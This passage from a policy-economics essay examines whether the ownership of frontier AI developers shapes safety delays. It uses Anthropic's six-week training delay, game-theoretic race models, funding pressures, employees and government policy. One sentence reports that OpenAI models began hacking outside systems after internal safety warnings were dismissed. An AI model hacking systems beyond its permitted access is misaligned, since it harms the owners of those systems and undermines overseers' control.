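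The size of the rise also makes the delay an unlikely cause. By the share count Lichtenberg reported, the company's value rose by roughly $250 billion in a day. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Even if a six-week delay to one training run made all of Anthropic's future profit arrive six weeks late, the company's value would fall by only about 1.1%, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Losing customers to a rival could cost more, but the effect of lost time alone would be hard to distinguish from daily share price movements of 6%. Researchers would need about 230 similar announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.1% effect.

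Existing products also stayed on sale, so the delay didn't reduce current revenue, and the reaction is a weak test of investors' patience. It is an even weaker test of their concern for other people, since share prices mostly don't reflect harm that shareholders never pay for.

The rise in the share price counts against the strong prediction that investors will immediately punish any listed developer that announces a safety delay. The price might have risen further without the delay, but investors didn't sell in a panic.

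### Two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

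The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, so the model they begin training in January should be better than the one they would have begun in November. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of continued research can make up for much of the delay.

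Lifland expects the 14-day wait before using new models in AI research to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work would be automated about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

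Anthropic accepted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the law should require of the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so the waits would total 84 days.

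These estimates measure time, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer. Six weeks could be valuable even if they didn't delay dangerous capabilities at all, provided the company used them to prevent theft of the weights. It is unknown whether Anthropic will succeed, and the company itself will judge whether it has made enough progress by January.

A delay that barely slows the company also costs its owners little. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. The pause in general release could be the more expensive of the November decisions, because it withholds finished models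 from paying customers, some launches have already been delayed, and it ends only when the filters are good enough.

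## Competition, capital and staff as rival explanations

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because Anthropic's rivals are so close behind, and those rivals would be just as close if Anthropic had different owners. Whoever owns them, developers also need money, staff and the tolerance of governments. Each of these forces could weaken any effect of ownership, reverse it, or only make it hard to detect.

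### Releasing before a rival does

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. The system gets better and safer the longer a firm works on it, though each extra month helps less than the last. The firm that releases first takes more than half the market. In the simplest version, a firm that releases at time t earns

profit = e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share

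Here q(t) is the system's quality, and r is the discount rate, which is higher for an impatient owner. Harm to the public doesn't appear in the formula, because the firms ignore it.

A firm without a rival waits until quality is growing no faster than r. With a rival, each firm gains by releasing slightly before the other. This moves the release earlier, to the date when going first is worth no more than following.

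Suppose a system covers about a tenth of the remaining distance to perfect quality each month, and the first firm to release takes 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a patient owner who discounts profit by 1% a month would release after about 24 months without a rival, and an impatient one who discounts by 2% would release after about 18. In a race, two patient owners would release after 7.2 months and two impatient owners after 5.7. Patience delays release by six months without a rival but by only about six weeks in a race, so this kind of competition weakens the effect of ownership without removing it.

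The weakest assumption in Qi's model is that more development always makes a system safer, since extra training can also make an AI system better at hacking. Qi also finds that firms release less prematurely when they give more weight to the harm, and an owner's concern for other people would increase that weight.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers in which a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of the threshold, each developer's disregard for the danger it creates for the other two accounts for 0.005, and competition for customers accounts for the remaining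 0.075. Doubling every owner's discount rate would raise the threshold only from 0.083 to 0.09. Without competition for customers, the same change would double the threshold from 0.0075 to 0.015.

These figures depend partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains an average of about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65%.

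In this model, if one cautious developer cut its capabilities research almost to nothing, its two rivals would slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6%.

Races can also give owners more influence. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two firms interested only in profit may restrain each other if the danger is great enough, because each knows that the other will race if it does. Restraint is easier for patient firms, and would also be easier for firms that counted harm to society. It is harder when firms can hide what their internal models can do.

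*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are enough firms in the market, they race even if they expect winning to have negative value. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris also notes that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly. A trust that investors can't easily overrule could make such a commitment more believable, in which case ownership would matter more in a race than outside one. In Gan's model, however, rivals may respond by speeding up when the prize for winning is small.

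Competition can even cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technology, where each can learn whether the technology is safe by watching the other's release. The firms may release too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe, but when it is riskier, each may wait for the other to release first. A developer that holds back a model for this reason looks cautious, but it is only waiting to learn from a rival's release.

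A developer's position in the race also affects its willingness to slow down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants worked in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. Alphabet's record fits this, since the same two founders controlled the company when it held LaMDA back and when it rushed to release Bard after ChatGPT.

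### Can a cautious developer stay at the frontier?

Some writers on AI governance argue that only companies that maximise profit can stay among the leading developers. Each generation of models costs more to train, so developers need more outside money and computing power. These writers expect suppliers of both to prefer a company that seems certain to sell what it builds. A developer that might withhold a finished model for the public's sake would therefore lose its funding and fall behind, unless it also began to maximise profit.

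In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues that even well-meaning guardians may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss also thinks that an unusual structure may put off investors and talented staff.

Anthropic is the obvious counterexample. It has an unusual structure and a public commitment to safety, yet it had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Defenders of the argument could reply that investors put money in because they expected Anthropic to keep releasing models quickly. The argument is stronger for a developer that forgoes profit year after year than for one that occasionally delays a release by a few weeks.

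If the argument is even partly right, competition also distorts the evidence by hiding a real effect of ownership. A developer whose owners made it extremely cautious would have dropped out of the leading group, so it would be missing from comparisons of frontier companies. The remaining developers would then look more alike than developers under the full range of owners.

### Computing bills and staged funding

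By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing and will need more. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported the following February that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030.

A developer's bills fall due whether or not it delays a release, but a delay loses revenue that might have paid them. If the $800 billion Anthropic owes were spread evenly over ten years, it would have to pay $80 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, so it has to keep growing, and any owner would worry about a delay that slowed its growth. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, enough to cover such bills for more than a year and a half without any revenue, so it can easily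 afford to wait six weeks.

Some commitments are also less fixed than they look. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full monthly rate, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion, the charge for the notice period. If SpaceX left, Anthropic might need an emergency move to other suppliers, which PitchBook (2026) estimates would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

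With staged funding, an investor pays part of the money upfront and the rest when the company reaches agreed milestones. In April 2026, Amazon committed $5 billion to Anthropic upfront and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Suppose one milestone were worth $5 billion and required a certain revenue by the end of June. Delaying a launch from May to July for safety reasons could cost Anthropic that payment, so Amazon could put pressure on the decision without having a vote.

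Lenders can have the same effect. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought chips from Google, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. The rent on those chips is still due during a delay.

Bills and milestones weaken the effect of ownership, because a trustee and a profit-seeking investor would face the same ones. But a developer's cash depends partly on its ownership. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, and Alphabet's laboratory can draw on advertising profits. Comparing only developers with equal amounts of cash would therefore leave out one way ownership might affect delay.

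### Owners who are also rivals or suppliers

Several large investors in AI developers also compete with them or sell to them. Google, which owns roughly 14% of Anthropic according to *The State of AI*, develops competing models and supplies Anthropic with computing power. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service.

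A shareholder that also competes with the developer may gain from a delay. Suppose releasing a model late costs Anthropic $1 billion in profit, and customers who switch to Google bring Google $300 million. Google loses $140 million as a shareholder but gains $300 million as a competitor, so it is $160 million better off. This reverses the usual expectation that shareholders want an early release. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic also bought less computing from Google.

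Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest to get early access to new technology or to find customers for their own products. An investor with those aims may dislike a delay even if it barely affects the value of its shares. But these investors may have little formal control. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google's stake in Anthropic came with no voting rights or board seat.

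### Employees with shares and employees with doubts

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees were about to sell shares to investors at a valuation of around $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave staff a financial reason to demand Altman's return, although many were also loyal to him or angry that the board had explained so little. At Anthropic, some employees sold shares privately before the listing, which gives more of them the chance to sell, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

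Other employees press for caution. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The founders held most of the shareholder votes, but the pressure came from engineers the company would have struggled to replace.

Warnings from staff often achieve less. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

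Unvested shares give employees a mild reason to dislike delay and a much stronger reason not to resign if the company doesn't delay. Suppose a worried researcher has $5 million of shares that have not yet vested. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% would cost the researcher $100,000, but resigning in protest would cost the full $5 million.

Staff pressure weakens the effect of ownership because developers of every kind hire from the same small group of researchers. At OpenAI, staff pressure helped to reverse Altman's dismissal. It can also make the effect of ownership harder to identify. If safety-minded people join Anthropic because of its trust and then insist on careful testing, the trust has made the company more cautious without the trustees doing anything.

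### Governments that slow developers down or hurry them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after struggling to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This delay was unrelated to safety or to Liang Wenfeng's control of the company, but someone comparing release dates at DeepSeek and American developers could mistake the effect of export controls for an effect of ownership.

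Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, but mostly by agreement with the developers. Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 to its partners without the British tests. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline earlier in the year is a rare case of a government forcing a delay.

Qi warns that compulsory waiting periods could backfire if developers have to stop improving a model once they submit it. In the earlier example, two patient owners would release after 7.2 months. If the law required a three-month wait, they would submit their models after 4.2 months and release them on the same date, with three fewer months of improvement. A minimum quality standard would avoid this. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a standard, since it requires extra testing of the largest models.

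Political pressure in the United States has mostly favoured speed. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu summarises it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The same week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026).

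The government can also punish restraint. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. The dispute was about how the models could be used rather than when they would be deployed, but a developer that depends on government contracts might take it into account before announcing a long pause.

Competition law may discourage developers from pausing together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that regulators could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. Even if the risk is exaggerated, it may stop each company's lawyers from approving a deal. A developer that wants to slow down would then have to do so alone, when it has the most to lose by waiting.

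American developers all face roughly the same laws, so the laws explain little of the difference between them. A strict rule would hide the effect of ownership, because developers would have to release on the same day whether or not their owners wanted to wait.

### Cautious founders choose cautious structures

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and later created a trust to protect their mission. Their views could explain both the trust and the deployment delays, even if the trust has no effect.

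An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose half of all founders are cautious and delay a risky model by 10 weeks, while the rest delay it by two weeks. Four-fifths of the cautious founders set up a trust, and so do one-fifth of the others. Companies with a trust will then delay by 8.4 weeks on average and those without one by 3.6 weeks, a gap due entirely to differences between the founders.

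Protective structures would look weaker than they are if founders adopted them because they expected to be tempted and wanted somebody to stop them, or if founders who were not especially cautious adopted them to reassure recruits and regulators. Leaders also influence which structures last. Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status within a few years, so the companies that still have that status are partly those whose leaders wanted to keep it. The decision to list may likewise depend on leaders' views on safety, which Altman cited when he put off OpenAI's share offering.

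The best evidence would come from companies that changed either their ownership structure or their leader, but not both. Musk ran xAI before and after its listing, and Altman led OpenAI before and after its restructuring, but both companies' models and rivals changed at the same time. Anthropic may eventually provide a better test, because once the founders' special share lapses, its trust will have to work without most of the people who designed it.

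### Weeks and years

Studies of ordinary firms mostly measure behaviour over years. Asker and colleagues looked at annual investment, and Bernstein followed patents long after companies had listed. By contrast, OpenAI's halt in September 2026 lasted 11 days, and the public waited about nine weeks for a Mythos-class model.

An owner's discount rate matters much less over such short periods. Suppose one owner discounts the future at 10% a year and another at 20%. The first values $10 billion of profit ten years away at about $3.9 billion today, and the second at only $1.6 billion, so they could disagree about a long research project. If a delay moves $10 billion of profit back by six weeks, it costs the patient owner about $110 million and the impatient one about $210 million. The difference is only 1% of the profit, and a small change in the danger or in the number of customers lost would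 outweigh it. Even if findings about patience are correct for factories and laboratories, they therefore have little bearing on short delays.

Research on quarterly targets applies more directly. If a model that would earn $2 billion a month slips from 1 December to mid-January, the developer earns $2 billion less in the fourth quarter. An executive whose shares vest in February might care about that far more than someone who only applied a discount rate to the delayed income.

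Owners also act slowly. Shareholders usually elect directors once a year, and one seat that Anthropic's trust fills stayed empty for more than four months. An 11-day halt ends before anyone could replace a director because of it. Executives make the decision themselves in a short pause, though they may consider how owners will react. Ownership is more likely to affect a delay that lasts through a funding round or an election of directors.
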